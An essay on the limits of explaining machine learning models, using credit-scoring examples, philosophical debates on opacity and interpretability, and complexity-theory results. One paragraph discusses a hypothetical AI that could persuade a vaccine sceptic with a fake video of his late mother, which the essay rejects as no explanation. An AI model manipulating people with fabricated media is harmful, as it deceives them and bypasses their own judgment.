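# The limits of explaining machine learning models, and what unexplained models can teach

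## What it means to explain a machine learning model

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. The resulting program, called a model, is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan applicant's records, into an output, such as the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Some models are short enough to read in a minute. Others predict very well, but nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they get from input to output. These are called black boxes, or opaque models.

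Black-box models raise two questions for computer scientists and philosophers of science. The first is whether every such model has an explanation that a person could follow. The second is whether a model that remains unexplained can still help people understand its subject, such as a disease, a protein, a game or a theorem. Both answers depend on what counts as an explanation, and the example of a refused loan shows how many things the word can mean.

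### Training and parameters

Training starts from data with known answers. The American credit-scoring company FICO released one such data set, which *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) uses to compare models. It covers 10,459 customers who applied for a credit line secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each and a record of whether the customer was ever more than 90 days overdue within a two-year period. The developer picks a general form for the model, and a training program adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters, until the outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

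In a neural network most of the parameters are weights. The network consists of small units arranged in layers, and each unit does the same simple thing with the numbers that reach it:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and f is a fixed function, for instance one that replaces any negative number with zero. The output goes to the units of the next layer. The weights start random. The training program runs examples through the network, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

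Nobody writes these weights by hand, partly because people often know the right answer without knowing the rule. People can tell a photograph of a dog from one of a cat, but no one can write down how to do it from the brightness of the pixels. Training a model requires examples of the right answers but not the rule. There are also far too many weights for anyone to watch as they change. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) puts the typical model at millions of weights and the largest at trillions.

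Training favours any method of matching the recorded answers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton imagines a data set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball and still score well on new images from the same source.

### One refusal, three models

In March 2026 Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, introduced a score that people can calculate themselves by adding up their points on twelve criteria. The total lies between 100 and 999. Suppose a lender used only three of these criteria and lent to anyone with at least 100 points. One applicant moved into a new flat eight months ago, got her first credit card the same week, and opened another current account three months ago. The points in the table are SCHUFA's, but the applicant, the pass mark and the averages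 are fictitious.

| Criterion | Her record | Her points | Highest possible | Average, applicants who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 8 months | 6 | 94 | 10 | 60 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 8 months | 14 | 81 | 45 | 50 |
| Account and card enquiries or openings in the past year | 2 | 44 | 117 | 50 | 90 |
| Total | | 64 | 292 | 105 | 200 |

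The lender refused her because her total is 36 points short of the pass mark. Anyone with the table can check the sum, but the sum does not settle which criterion to name as the reason. American lenders face this choice regularly, because the law entitles refused applicants to the principal reasons. The official US guidance, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts more than one method. Two of these methods give different main reasons for her refusal, both correct, from the same table. A lender may compare her with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and name the factors on which she falls furthest below their average. The main reason is then her credit card, where she is 31 points behind, against 6 for enquiries and 4 for the address. If the lender compares her with all applicants instead, the main reason is her address, where she is 54 points behind, against 46 for enquiries and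 36 for the card.

She may care more about what would have changed the outcome. Without the credit card, she would have scored 112 and passed. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people who have no card, ten more than she gets for a card as new as hers. She would also have had one enquiry or opening instead of two, which earns 82 points instead of 44.

A person could write a table like this by hand, but training can also produce one. *FasterRisk* (2022) presents a method that learns small whole-number scores from data, including data from FICO.

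A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. Suppose the lender's tree has two questions: whether the applicant has had two or more enquiries or openings in the past year and, if so, whether she has lived at her address for less than two years. If both answers are yes, she is refused. The reason is her path through the tree, and the age of her credit card cannot be a separate part of it, because the tree has no question about that. So two easily understood models agree on the refusal but differ on the reason. Trees this small are realistic. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) reports one with two levels, trained on the FICO data, although a tree with five levels was more accurate.

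A modest neural network with FICO's 23 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output has 12,601 parameters, more than the number of customers in the data set. Suppose it gives the applicant a 23 per cent risk of default, and the lender's limit is 20. The literal answer to "why 23?" is the calculation, which takes about 12,400 multiplications, with additions in between. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need about 34 hours to reach the same 23 per cent, and would still have no explanation to give the applicant.

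No single one of the network's 12,601 numbers is the penalty for an enquiry. In the points score, going from one enquiry to two subtracts 38 points for every applicant. In the network, the same change may raise the estimated risk for one applicant and lower it for another, depending on the other 22 inputs. Getting a shorter answer requires a separate method, applied after training, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution, for example, scores each input by its share in the output. A post-hoc explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, and measuring that takes experiments.

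### Four things to ask for

The applicant asked about one output, but a regulator might ask for the model's general rule, which covers how it would treat any applicant. The points score's table is that rule. A good explanation of one refusal by the network, however, may not help explain the next.

A developer might want to know how training produced the model, for instance why the weights took the values they did when another run on the same data would have produced different ones. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews several attempts by philosophers to distinguish such questions. Anders Søgaard, for example, distinguishes not knowing why a network gives a certain output from not knowing why its training data led to the parameters it has. Someone could know either without knowing the other.

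And a banker or an economist might ask what the model reveals about the world. Do people who have just moved really repay less reliably, and if so, why? Even the most open score may be little help with these questions. SCHUFA's only stated reason for counting time at the current address is that "the statistics show" a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who moved recently. Perhaps recent movers are younger, or have just separated, or pay higher rents, but they would get the same points in each case.

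Complaints about the new score suggest that people notice the gap. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) collects cases that reached the German consumer federation's advice centres between March and May 2026. One person asked what a flat had to do with their finances. Another had more than €300,000 at hand and no debts, scored 695, and felt wronged. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are. But these people wanted to know what the criteria had to do with paying one's bills, and publishing the rule had not answered that question.

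### Secrecy, training and complexity

A model can be opaque for reasons unrelated to its inner workings. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, whose 2016 analysis Doboszewski and Elder summarise, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep the model secret, the reader may lack the technical training to understand it, or the model may be so large and intricate that even a trained reader with full access cannot follow it.

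The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Some American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has noted that, judging by its documentation, the model is not especially complicated. Publishing the model would remove most of that opacity, and some teaching would remove the rest. Neither would do much to explain a network with a trillion weights, which is opaque because of its complexity. The doubt about whether some models can be explained at all comes from this kind of opacity.

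Most of this literature starts from the definition of epistemic opacity that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), which others later applied to machine learning. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

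Opacity in the weaker sense can vary between people and change over time. The points table is opaque to the applicant only until she reads it, and COMPAS is opaque to a defendant but not to the firm that sells it. Essential opacity cannot be removed by time or schooling, because it comes from the observer's own cognitive limits. Humphreys had in mind computations so fast and complex that no human or group of humans could in practice reproduce or understand them. A person doing one multiplication a second would take about 32,000 years to do a trillion.

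Whether a network is essentially opaque depends on which of its steps count as "relevant". Humphreys grants that a step in a mathematical proof may matter to one reader's justification and be too trivial to count for another, and that what is relevant varies with the kind of process. If every multiplication in a network is relevant, the largest networks will always be opaque to humans. But if a person needs only the broader patterns that the multiplications carry out, having too many to follow doesn't make a network essentially opaque, just as nobody has to track each molecule of a gas to explain its pressure. A person could go through the small loan network's steps in 34 hours, so their number does not make it essentially opaque, yet going through them all explains nothing to the applicant.

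### Explanations have an audience

In 1976, Congress amended the US law on equal access to credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which argues for giving consumers reasons because they should benefit from knowing, for example, that the problem was their short residence in the area or a recent change of job. The CFPB's guidance is also meant to help applicants, and it advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to do so. The lender must name the factors that actually counted, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness, but need not explain how or why they counted. A list of four factors would be almost useless to an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

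An explanation can also fail by including too much, as a European case shows. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and that merely handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, as in the missing credit card example above.

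An explanation of a model is an account of why the model gives the outputs it does, and it must suit a stated person and purpose. Unless both are stated, no one can judge whether the explanation succeeds.

Lipton found that researchers wanted "interpretability" for several reasons: trust in the model, clues about causes, confidence that the model will work under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. A model may meet one of these aims and fail another. For example, Lipton observes that people may trust a model to predict crime rates accurately but not to account for racial bias in its training data.

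Researchers also disagree about which properties make a model interpretable. Some require that a person be able to work through the whole model in reasonable time. Others require only that each part have an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure be well understood mathematically. Lipton concludes that no family of models is automatically interpretable, since a sufficiently deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight in a simple model can be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Under the strictest definition, which is also the easiest to apply consistently, a model is interpretable only if its form is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.

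### Understanding a model and understanding with it

A model's phenomenon is the part of the world the model is about. For the loan models, it is how people come to repay their debts or fall behind on them. Buijsman and Durán report that Srećković and colleagues distinguish process explanations, which concern how a model arrived at a prediction, from phenomenon explanations, which concern the thing predicted. Srećković and colleagues think machine learning obstructs both. Training looks for correlations without a theory of the causes behind them, and an opaque model hides even the correlations, so nobody can design an experiment to test them.

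Still, having one sort of explanation does not guarantee having the other. Lipton notes that a borrower who knows how a credit score works can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. She understands the model well enough to raise her score without having learned why people default.

The reverse case, in which a model people cannot follow helps them understand the phenomenon better, is harder to judge. Doboszewski and Elder note that scientists may come to trust an instrument without understanding how it works, and they argue that an opaque model can earn trust in a similar way when other methods independently check its results. But a reliable model does not necessarily provide understanding. A banker could have a black box that predicted every default correctly and still not know why people default. The banker could run invented applicants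 through the model or look for what its most surprising refusals have in common, but philosophers disagree about whether what the banker learned would amount to understanding.

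## Arguments that some models cannot be explained, and the replies

Some writers think that most models worth building will always be as hard to explain as the small loan network. In December 2020, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that machine learning could be fundamentally unexplainable. Its author worked on a product with explainability as a selling point and hoped the problems could be fixed. The author described the essay as a source of intuitions, and announced four reasons but developed only three.

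The essay counts a prediction as explained if people can learn how the inputs and their interactions led to it, what would have changed it, and how confident they can be in it and why. It suggests that for almost every problem where machine learning is attractive, such an explanation would cost more than it is worth. Saying that explanation is too expensive is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible, and the essay alternates between the two claims.

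### The Higgs boson and the loan

The essay's first reason is that some problems are too complex, and it compares a lending model with particle physicists. The physicists concluded from a huge amount of data that a particle called the Higgs boson exists. An outsider who asks them why will either get a simplified answer that explains nothing or be told to study physics for 6 to 20 years. The lending model set a limit of $14,200 on a loan to a man called Steve. A true explanation of that figure would involve about 315 billion parameters that mattered to it and 696 billion others. The essay supposes that someone might master them in 10 or 20 years, but could then explain the loan only to another automated risk analyst. It concludes that the model is no more unexplainable than the physicists.

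A later retelling, *a parable of explainability*, adds that physics looks simpler than it is. Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, is short, but applying it to a real problem can take billions of computations.

Still, a subject that only specialists understand differs from one that nobody understands. Outsiders can learn the physics. New students do so every year, and they can then check their teachers' work and calculate what the data would have looked like without the particle. Nobody can do this for the lending model, and no one has ever taught or completed the 10 or 20 years of study that the essay describes. The essay also assumes that the model divides into smaller models of shopping habits, credit history and so on, each of them partly explainable, and it calls this assumption optimistic.

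The comparison with physics works only if a network can be divided into meaningful pieces. If it can, a team could share them out, as physicists share out their subject, and the network would be no less explainable than physics. If it can't, there is no explanation shorter than the calculation itself. One reader of the retelling objected that a physicist can at least offer a rough lay version, whereas an explanation of a model might need 33 million terms before anything became clear. The reader thought this was a difference of degree. It may be, but a person can complete 20 years of study within a career and could not work through a trillion multiplications by hand in that time.

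### Dull problems and different audiences

The essay's second reason is that some problems are within human reach but too boring for anyone to learn. Its examples include telling two kinds of bacterial infection apart on a dental scan, pricing a new sparkling water, and working out what makes a picture of a hiking pole attractive to middle-class Slovenians over 54. Suppose a model flags a card withdrawal as fraud mainly because it was for $340 on a Monday, but would have accepted $320, or the same amount on a Tuesday. Understanding the difference would take two weeks of studying card transactions, which few people would be willing to do.

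A reader replied that these problems are more interesting than they look. Reading blotches on dental scans could help prevent gum disease, for example, and studying fraud shows how cheats adapt. A simpler reply is that a model isn't unexplainable just because nobody has bothered to explain it. The refused loan applicant would also find two weeks of credit analysis tedious, but she has a reason to want the result, and one analyst could do the work for thousands of applicants.

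The third reason is that an explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. The essay describes an imaginary AI system that has designed a vaccine and must explain to a sceptic why the vaccine is safe. The system could produce a thousand pages on statistics, biology and the scientific method, but a fake video of the sceptic's late mother and the local priest praising vaccines would probably work better. The essay is right that explanations depend on their audience, but this shows only that a model may need several explanations. The video doesn't count as one because nothing in it depends on how the system reached its prediction, so it would persuade the sceptic equally well if the vaccine were dangerous.

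### Messy worlds and growing models

The technology writer David Weinberger argues that some models are hard to explain because the world is complex. An essay of his, introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021), calls the inexplicability of such models "not a drawback but a truth". In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), he goes further and calls the world "the ultimate black box". His argument is roughly that what happens in the world depends on vast numbers of particulars that affect one another, and a model that predicts well must capture many of them. People can follow only a few at a time, so a model simple enough to follow will leave out much of what matters.

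The weak point of the argument is that it infers that a model must be complicated because the world is. A model can be complicated because its subject is, but also because nothing in its training favored a simpler one. A great variety of events can also have a short explanation, as Newton's laws do for planets, tides and thrown stones. Loan defaults may have a similarly short explanation or many unrelated causes, depending on the borrowers, and we cannot tell which just because a complicated model predicts them.

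*On AI "Black Boxes"* describes a related idea, computational irreducibility, which holds that even someone with complete information about a system may have no quicker way to find out what it will do than to go through all the steps. The piece also mentions its author's long-held suspicion that neural networks would stay inscrutable to human reason. But irreducibility concerns prediction, and a system can be hard to predict even when its rules are short and clear. Three bodies pulling on one another by gravity follow Newton's equations, yet no general formula gives their positions at every later time. Astronomers know why the bodies move as they do but have to calculate their paths step by step. A large network presents the opposite difficulty, because a computer finds its output quickly but the rules that produce it take billions of numbers to specify.

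Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that as models grow, explanations must leave out more of what lay behind each prediction. Experiments have found that too much information overwhelms people and spoils an explanation, so explanations have a maximum useful length, while models have no such limit on their size. Looking at the training data instead is no easier. One person checking ImageNet, a widely used collection of 14 million labelled images, would need over 40 years at 30 seconds an image, working eight hours a day. A thousand people reading at a normal speed would need nearly four years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

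Sarkar concludes that explanation may never catch up with the models, but that this matters less than it seems. People explain their own behaviour well enough without describing their neurons. A child who took his brother's dessert can say that his brother stole a sausage from him first, and his mother doesn't ask for more. Models can also be useful before anyone explains them, or even when they are wrong. For centuries, astronomers accurately predicted the planets' movements with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Explanations take labour and computing time, and users of everyday tools such as search suggestions rarely want them.

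These consolations are most convincing when little is at stake. Sarkar grants that errors in diagnosing disease or predicting crime are harmful enough to make explanation essential, and that a general model built for trivial tasks may end up being used for serious ones. One of the paper's reviewers was not convinced that the proposed remedies would work in high-risk uses.

The compression argument is also limited. A short explanation of a huge model must lose detail, but the loss matters only if the missing detail bears on the question. Sarkar himself points out that engineers describe flowing water with equations that ignore its molecules. The statement that the applicant would have been approved with one fewer credit card is equally short whether the model has a trillion parameters or twelve criteria. A short account of what the model would do for every possible applicant is much harder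 to find.

### The expert-system argument

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, claims to show that some models cannot be explained. Cheng compares large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, with expert systems, the dominant kind of AI program in the 1980s. Programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists, such as doctors, and turning their knowledge into "if this, then that" rules. The programs succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI.

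Cheng argues by contradiction. If someone could fully explain a language model, a set of rules that people can read would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so the rules could not cover everything the model does. Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly those that readable rules cannot capture.

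The term "expert system" has two senses in this argument. In one step it means any readable set of rules, but the evidence of weakness comes only from systems built by interviewing experts. Those systems contained what specialists could put into words and programmers had time to enter. Their failure is therefore weak evidence against rules found in other ways, such as FasterRisk's small scoring tables, which came from data.

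Any language model's calculation can be written out as a list of rules, such as "multiply these two numbers," "add this one," and "replace a negative result with zero." The list is exactly as capable as the model, and anyone could read any line of it. If the list counts as readable, then readable rules aren't always weak, and the argument fails. If the list is too long to count as readable, the argument comes down to length, which was Sarkar's point, and the history of expert systems adds nothing to it.

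Cheng anticipates this and insists that length isn't the obstacle. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese book, who cuts up oxen with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and so on. Cheng holds that no number of separate rules can capture quantities that all vary continuously with one another. Yet physicists can describe in a few lines of symbols how the sun and planets all pull on one another continuously. Language models also run on digital computers, which store numbers to a limited precision, and a given model accepts only a limited length of text. It therefore has a finite number of possible inputs, and a list with one rule for each would reproduce it perfectly. That list would be impossible to write or read because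 of its length.

Even if the contradiction held, it would show only that readable rules miss some of what the model does, not that they miss precisely the valuable part. Some of what they miss could be useless quirks and errors, and some of what they capture is valuable, which is why people paid for expert systems. Cheng's practical advice is more moderate than the thesis. Cheng supports research on the insides of networks to narrow the most dangerous blind spots, and recommends restricting what AI systems can do instead of relying on a full understanding of them.

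Cheng also argues that language models cannot explain themselves, citing a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. According to Cheng, the theorem shows that a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself from within. Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, states the theorem more accurately, as saying that any system of axioms expressive enough to model arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorem limits what can be proved from axioms, but it doesn't prevent a system from containing its own description, and programmers regularly write short programs that print their own full text. A trained network is also not a set of axioms. It produces each output by a finite calculation, which anyone with the weights can repeat. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that such a calculation cannot be explained by a person, another program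 or the model itself.

### Does complexity destroy explanation?

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable, however large they grow. They base this on four established accounts of scientific explanation, two of them from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In Hempel's first account, an explanation is a sound argument whose premises include at least one law and whose conclusion is the thing to be explained. His second account covers uncertain events and allows a statistical law that makes the outcome more probable. Wesley Salmon required an explanation to show how the event fits into the causal processes of the world. A more recent group, the new mechanists, ask for the parts and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, such as the molecules that assemble a protein and what each does.

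Erasmus and colleagues apply all four accounts to a network that sorts breast images by tissue density. In Hempel's first form, the premises are the network's weights, the rule that it picks the most probable class, and the image's numerical values, and the classification follows logically from them. Replacing one premise with a hundred that jointly imply it makes the argument longer and harder to follow, but the argument is still valid, so it is still an explanation. The same holds for the other three accounts. They conclude that making an explanation more complex does not make the thing it explains any less explainable, and they call this the indefeasibility thesis.

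Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation. They therefore reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people understand better. An interpretation may be approximate, and it may cover only part of the original explanation or only some outputs. By their definition, the loan network's 12,400 multiplications explain why the applicant was refused, but she lacks an interpretation.

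Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that they left out a fifth account. The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that science explains by unifying, which means deriving descriptions of many phenomena from a few patterns of argument used repeatedly. A set of patterns explains more if it covers more phenomena, needs fewer kinds of premise, and puts strict limits on how each pattern may be filled in. Newton's mechanics does very well on all three counts. The breast-image network has strict patterns, because only numbers from the image may go into certain places. But it covers only breast images and needs a huge number of premises, one for each weight. Prasetya concludes that the network is not explainable on Kitcher's account.

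Erasmus and Brunet (2022) give two answers in *Interpretability and Unification*. They first argue that a poor explanation is still an explanation. Kitcher's patterns are deductive arguments, and an argument from a less unified set is still a deductive argument, even if it adds less to understanding. They also argue that unification belongs to whole theories, not single explanations, and that AI research does unify. Researchers use the same training method for many different networks, and a network with the same design as the breast-image network can sort photographs into a thousand categories.

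The second answer addresses a different question, since a shared training method helps explain how networks in general come to work, but not why this network classified this image as dense. The first answer depends on whether explanation is a matter of degree, as Prasetya says it is for Kitcher. If it is, an argument that unifies almost nothing explains almost nothing, and whether to call it an explanation is a choice of words. Erasmus and Brunet accept Prasetya's suggestion to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable. Neither side thinks a person would gain understanding by reading through all the weights, so the dispute does not settle whether people can have explanations they can follow.

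### Labels, size and other remedies

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, in Communications of the ACM, gives another argument that some models cannot be explained. It treats explanation as inference in reverse, retracing the steps from a result to justify it. A network combines many numbers into one, and the combination cannot be undone, since a 5 might have come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4. But nobody needs to work backwards from the 5, because whoever runs the network can record every number along the way, change any of them and run it again. Explanation is still difficult because the recorded 2 and 3 have no obvious meaning, whereas the steps of a program that reasons in symbols usually have names.

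John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people make too much of the names given to a model's variables. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he considers a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems clear because of the words on it, but its mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's work. With random letters in place of the words, it looks about as mysterious as a neural network. Finding out whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees takes the same work as finding out whether a neuron does. Wentworth even sees an advantage in networks, because people are less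 likely to overestimate what they know when the units have no labels.

One commenter agreed with Wentworth's point but thought his title too strong, because a model's size also affects how easy it is to interpret. If one method needs five unlabelled parameters for a task and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The loan examples also suggest that Wentworth's argument applies better to quantities inside a model that no one measures directly. The lender fills in the "time at current address" row of a points table from the applicant's records, which anyone can check, so that label has a verifiable meaning. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, also asks what makes supposedly simple models interpretable. Most philosophers have passed over this question and studied black boxes instead.

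The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that the search for a definition is worth the trouble. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise it, her *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people want interpretability as a way to solve other problems, and that focusing on it makes greater transparency look like the only solution. For example, a lender worried about discrimination can compare how often the model wrongly rejects applicants from different groups without following its calculations. Similarly, the LessWrong essay's fourth reason, which it never develops, is that even an explanation everyone accepts usually does little to help people gather better data or remove biases.

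Krishnan's point is useful, but it has limits. Comparing error rates can show that a model treats one group worse without showing which input is responsible. Tests can also miss a fault that appears only under new conditions, as with the classifier that took every orange object for a basketball. Where the law entitles a refused applicant to reasons, error rates are not enough. Erasmus and colleagues find her case for other remedies compelling, but they still want to define the terms because so many writers confuse them.

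### Are people any easier to explain?

Some philosophers, including Alex London and John Zerilli, hold that opaque models pose no special problem, since human decision-makers pose similar ones. *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017) discusses related remarks by Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google. Psychologists have found that people often decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that this explanation may be wrong. Norvig suggested that developers could build machines that work in a similar way, by training one system to give answers and a second to explain them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that human experts perform reliably even though they rationalise afterwards, and that after-the-fact explanations of models can likewise support scientific knowledge if researchers check them against evidence.

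The charge that demanding explanations holds machines to a higher standard than people is partly justified. Nobody asks a loan officer for a record of her brain activity, so a rule that a lender must account for every weight in a network would demand far more of the machine. But an officer's stated reason is useful even when it is not the whole truth. If she says she refused one applicant because of a new credit card and then approves another with an equally new one, her manager can confront her about the difference and discipline her if necessary. *The Machines Learn But We Don't* similarly replies that people can be held accountable for their decisions. If a second system produces plausible reasons for a network's decisions, nobody is bound by those reasons unless someone tests whether they hold in other cases.

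Such tests are easier on a network than on a person. An auditor can submit the same application a thousand times with one fact changed, and earlier submissions won't affect a fixed model's answers, whereas a person might remember them and grow suspicious. The weakness of human explanations is thus a reason to ask no more of machines than a decision requires, but it isn't evidence that a given network's explanation is true. A lender who can run this experiment has less excuse than the officer for offering an untested explanation.

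### Explanations that only a machine can follow

A reader of the LessWrong essay asked whether advanced AI systems might be explainable to one another, for instance well enough for one to detect another's plan to break an agreement. A paper in Mind Matters (2020) places AI systems on a spectrum from programs that play noughts and crosses, which people can understand completely, to hypothetical superintelligent systems. The paper argues that no one could ever explain some of the decisions those superintelligent systems would make.

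In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes the problem precise using the conjecture P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. If it were true in a practical form, computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. They could then find the smallest possible circuit for a hard task, such as planning the shortest route through many cities, but nobody would have any idea why the circuit worked. The computer scientist Ryan Williams replied that computers could also find the shortest proof that it worked, although people might not be able to understand the proof.

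For Erasmus and colleagues, a proof like that could be an explanation that humans don't understand. If an explanation has to suit a particular audience, the proof explains the circuit only to a machine that can follow it. A simple program can still check a long proof line by line, and a person who understands that program has good reason to trust the circuit, but not to claim to know why it works.

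This also weakens another of Cheng's arguments, that using a larger system to explain a smaller one only moves the problem, because someone would then have to explain the larger system. People can check an explanation without understanding the system that produced it. If an opaque system reports that a lending model refuses anyone with two recent enquiries and a new address, a clerk can test that on a few hundred invented applicants. Checking is harder when the explanation is too long or strange for people to read. They may still be able to confirm that the model does what they asked, as with the circuit, but they may miss something in the explanation that they forgot to ask about.

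## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

Sarkar's argument that a short explanation of a huge model must lose detail seems right, but it leaves "short" and "detail" vague. Several computer scientists have defined such terms exactly and proved theorems about them. How widely each theorem applies depends on how well its definitions match what people want when they ask for an explanation.

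### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, give the example of 01 repeated a million times, a string of two million characters that one line of code can produce. If the string instead records two million coin tosses as 0s and 1s, the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be about as long as the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Programs are themselves strings of 0s and 1s, or bits, and for every thousand strings of a given length there is less than one program more than ten bits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

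Changing the programming language changes an object's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. An object can look irregular and still have low complexity. The digits of pi look random, for example, but a short program can print any number of them. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists.

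### Simpler explanations must differ somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to models. Rao defines an explanation of a model f as another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f give different outputs for at least one input.

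To prove this, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then the shortest program for g, which has length K(g), would also compute f. So K(f) would be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

All of this follows from the definitions. A perfect explanation must be able to replace the model, and a simple one must have a short program, so an explanation that was both perfect and simpler than the model would be a program shorter than the shortest one that computes the model, which is impossible. The proof uses no facts about neural networks and applies equally to a points score. It also doesn't show how often a simpler explanation would be wrong. A simple explanation of the loan network could be right about everyone who will ever apply and wrong only about an impossible applicant, such as one whose oldest credit card is older than she is.

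The theorem also does not show that large networks are complex. The loan network's 12,601 parameters, at 32 bits each, take up about 403,000 bits. The network's complexity cannot be much more than that, but it could be far less. If training had happened to produce a network that adds up SCHUFA's points, the network would be only as complex as the points table.

A network that learns a board game by playing against itself is a more extreme case. Its weights may fill gigabytes, but a short program containing only the rules of the game, the training procedure and the starting value of the random-number generator could reproduce them exactly, given enough computing time. By Kolmogorov's measure, the network is simple and the program explains it perfectly. But a short explanation isn't always one that people can follow, and nobody could learn from reading this program why the network rates one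 move above another.

### Allowing some error

Most people would accept an explanation that is occasionally wrong. Rao's general bound on error applies to the worst case, the largest difference between f and g on any input. For a yes-or-no model, one wrong answer makes this error as large as it can be, so the bound adds nothing to the gap theorem. For a model that outputs a finely graded probability, the bound is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which is tiny.

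Rao uses this bound to derive a trilemma for regulators: no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. The argument works if "negligible" means that the explanation is never wrong, but the proof does not cover an explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a million. Rao has a stronger case against rules that demand "full explainability" without stating how much error is acceptable.

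The average error of a short explanation does have a lower bound when the function is random. Suppose a lender records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which allows 1,048,576 combinations, and tosses a coin for each combination to decide whether to lend. Then almost certainly, any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits, or 18 per cent of the full table of decisions, will be wrong for at least a quarter of the combinations. The proof only works up to that length, although Rao states the result for explanations nearly as long as the table. That claim is too strong. An explanation could store three-quarters of the table and give the more common decision for the rest, and it would then be wrong for at most an eighth of the combinations.

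Nobody could learn such a table from examples, because the lender's verdicts are coin tosses and the known ones carry no information about the others. But a trained model that predicts well for new applicants must have picked up some regularity, and that regularity makes a shorter description possible.

Rao also considers smooth models, whose output changes only gradually as the inputs change. Anyone can describe such a model to a chosen accuracy by dividing the space of possible inputs into small boxes and listing one output per box. With ten slices for each of the loan network's 23 inputs, the list would have 10²³ entries. The list needs fewer boxes if the inputs vary together. In Rao's example, each data point has 1,000 measurements, but the data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, which reduces the exponent in the number of boxes from 1,000 to 10. Ten slices per dimension would still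 make ten billion boxes.

These numbers give the length of only one kind of description, and other kinds may be shorter. Rao states a lower limit for all smooth models, but a model that gives everyone the same output is a counterexample, because it is perfectly smooth and a single number describes it.

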